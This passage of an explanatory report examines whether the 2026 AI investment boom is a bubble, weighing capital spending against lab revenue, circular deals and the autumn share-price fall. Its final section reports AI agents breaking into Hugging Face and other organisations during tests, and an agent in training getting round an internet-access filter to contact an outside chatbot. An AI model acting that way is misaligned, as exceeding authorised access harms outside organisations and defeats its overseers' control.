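Capital spending is money spent on things that last, such as buildings and computers. The totals for the four companies come from the Financial Times, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), so the final total may be higher.

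Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that takes in $5 billion in September has a run rate of $60 billion, even if its revenue for the whole year is only half that. Sherwood News reported OpenAI's 2025 figure in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and The Business Times reported the August figure in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026).

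The later figures for OpenAI conflict. Axios relied on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. In December, a post on the Korean investment blog The Next Investment, *오픈AI 매출 두 달째 제자리…AI 버블 귀환인가, 성장통인가?* (2026), put OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion for the second month running and said South Korea's share index had dropped 5% in response. The blog's figure is unconfirmed. Reuters based *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) on one source.

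The two laboratories had a combined revenue run rate of about $115 billion to $135 billion, depending on which OpenAI figure is right. The four companies therefore planned to spend five to seven times as much on buildings and equipment as the two best-known sellers of language models were earning.

That ratio is misleading because much of the spending serves other business. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Google and Meta use AI chips to rank search results and choose advertisements, which made money long before ChatGPT. The four companies also rent computers to thousands of customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratio also ignores that a data centre bought in 2026 can earn money for years. If the equipment lasts five years, $725 billion comes to $145 billion a year, close to the laboratories' revenue.

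Spreading the cost helps for only a few years, though. By the fifth year, a company that spends the same amount every year is paying for a fifth of each of five purchases, which adds up to a full year's spending. The ratio also leaves out electricity, salaries and interest, which in that respect makes the position look better than it is.

Gartner (2026) calculated that data centre owners would need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. If companies keep spending at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that owners might have to value it in their accounts at less than they paid. Axios has published forecasts of up to $7 trillion in spending by 2030 and up to $3.6 trillion in revenue from it, according to Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble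 has partially burst, but the major risk remains*.

These forecasts may count different things, but a rough check gives a similar result. If OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $135 billion in 2026 and doubled it every year, they would take in a total of about $4.2 trillion from 2026 to 2030, half of what Gartner's calculation requires. Other companies also pay for data centres, but the two laboratories can't pass all their revenue on to the data centres' owners.

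### The fall in share prices

Investors began to act on such worries in the autumn of 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October and had fallen 11.6% by late November. Nvidia, the biggest maker of AI chips, had fallen 48% from its peak for the year, and the memory-chip maker Micron had fallen 53%. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that seven of the largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a month and a half. It also reports that the Nasdaq index fell 5.28% on Friday 20 November, but Fakti.bg gives almost the same figure for the whole week.

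The reported causes of the fall in share prices had little to do with what AI could do, and prices could have fallen just as far if every model had been twice as good. Analysts mentioned the cost of data centres, the debt behind them, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and the November elections, in which many places held ballots on restricting data centres. No major model had failed, and nobody had shown that the recent test scores were wrong.

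The European Central Bank warned about circular links between AI companies, which invest in and promise to buy from each other. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, the laboratory has more computers, and both look more valuable, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The arrangement can still make sense if customers arrive later, but if they don't, the two companies lose value together. Falling share prices also make it harder to raise money. This can delay data centres and reduce chip orders, which can push share prices down further.

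A bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what future income can justify, so whether this was one depends on what the companies will earn. In *The AI Bubble*, the economist Baker (2026) thinks it was, and he welcomes the fall because a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does less damage the sooner it bursts. He accepts that people with pensions and index funds will lose money through no fault of their own. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) describes worries about the financial system and the wider economy. The 1980s gave no comparable reason for worry, since investment in expert systems was roughly 0.02% of American output in 1985. The four companies' plans for 2026 come to more than 2%, though they will spend some of the money abroad.

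The argument against a collapse is that AI companies have real customers and earnings. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), an opinion column, argues that prices in most bubbles rise without any earnings to support them, whereas AI companies' earnings have jumped and their valuations are moderate. After the fall, Nvidia's shares cost less relative to its profits than those of many Indian software companies. OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled in 2025, from $6 billion. Few of the internet companies that failed in 2000 had comparable revenue or earnings.

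But a share price that is low relative to this year's profit is a bargain only if the profit lasts. Much of Nvidia's income comes from other AI companies' capital spending, so it would shrink if they built fewer data centres. The column predicts this for 2027, along with the collapse of many circular deals. Demand from ordinary businesses is also uncertain. Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to within two years, but it predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

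Even proof that AI is useful wouldn't settle the dispute, because booms in useful technologies have collapsed before. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill put money into British railway shares. According to The Economist, a crash followed, and the companies then used the capital they had raised to connect the country. In the United States, J. P. Morgan bought up struggling railways cheaply in the 1880s and made his fortune from them. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes internet equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. When Haigh wrote about it a quarter of a century later, its sales and profits were higher, but it no longer ranked among the top 50.

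A company can grow and still be a bad investment if investors paid too much for its shares. Suppose it earns $1 a share and investors pay $100 for each share because they expect rapid growth. Ten years later it earns $3 a share, but investors now expect ordinary growth and pay only 20 times its earnings. The share price has fallen from $100 to $60, although earnings per share have tripled.

Some bubbles leave more of use behind than others. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, argued that the cryptocurrency bubble left almost nothing useful except some programmers with better skills, while even the fraud at the telephone company WorldCom helped to start a boom in fibre-optic cable. Railway track and buried cable last for decades. AI chips go out of date much sooner, so a long slump would waste more of the money invested. But the buildings, power lines and trained models would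 last, and the models cost far less to run than to create.

By early December the fall in share prices had not become an AI winter. Anthropic raised $91 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, the day before the Nasdaq fell steeply. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal concluded that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had burst, but that nobody could yet tell whether the larger one would burst too.

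### Pauses over safety

The present boom could also slow for a reason that earlier booms did not face. In 2026, laboratories delayed work because their systems were too capable or too hard to control.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and described the changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

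By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a wider pause covering all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Five days before, an agent in training had got round a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

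Programs in the earlier booms disappointed customers because they could do too little, and better programs would have helped. Nobody had to stop work on XCON for fear that it would attack another company. Here, greater ability was part of the problem. These failures were also defects in the product, because a model that doesn't stay within its instructions can be impossible to sell even if it is close to specialists on every test of skill.

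So far the pauses have probably cost investors little. A data centre that costs $10 billion and lasts five years loses about $38 million in value every week, whether or not anyone uses it. Two idle weeks would waste less than 1% of its cost, but an idle year would waste a fifth. A laboratory can also use its computers to serve existing customers while training is paused. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since the S&P 500 reached its record less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its widest pause.

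Advertising doesn't explain the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company disclosed before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. A sceptic might still see the announcements as advertising, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also calling it powerful. Haigh borrows the word "critihype" for warnings that make a technology seem more important.

A worse accident could cause a collapse, even though these pauses did not. Senator warned in January 2026 that companies racing to be first might release systems without understanding the risks, and that a disaster would bring heavy regulation and cut off funding for both products and research. Better models reduce the risk that customers will find AI useless, but they can increase the risk of a disaster, because a weaker system could not have broken into Hugging Face.
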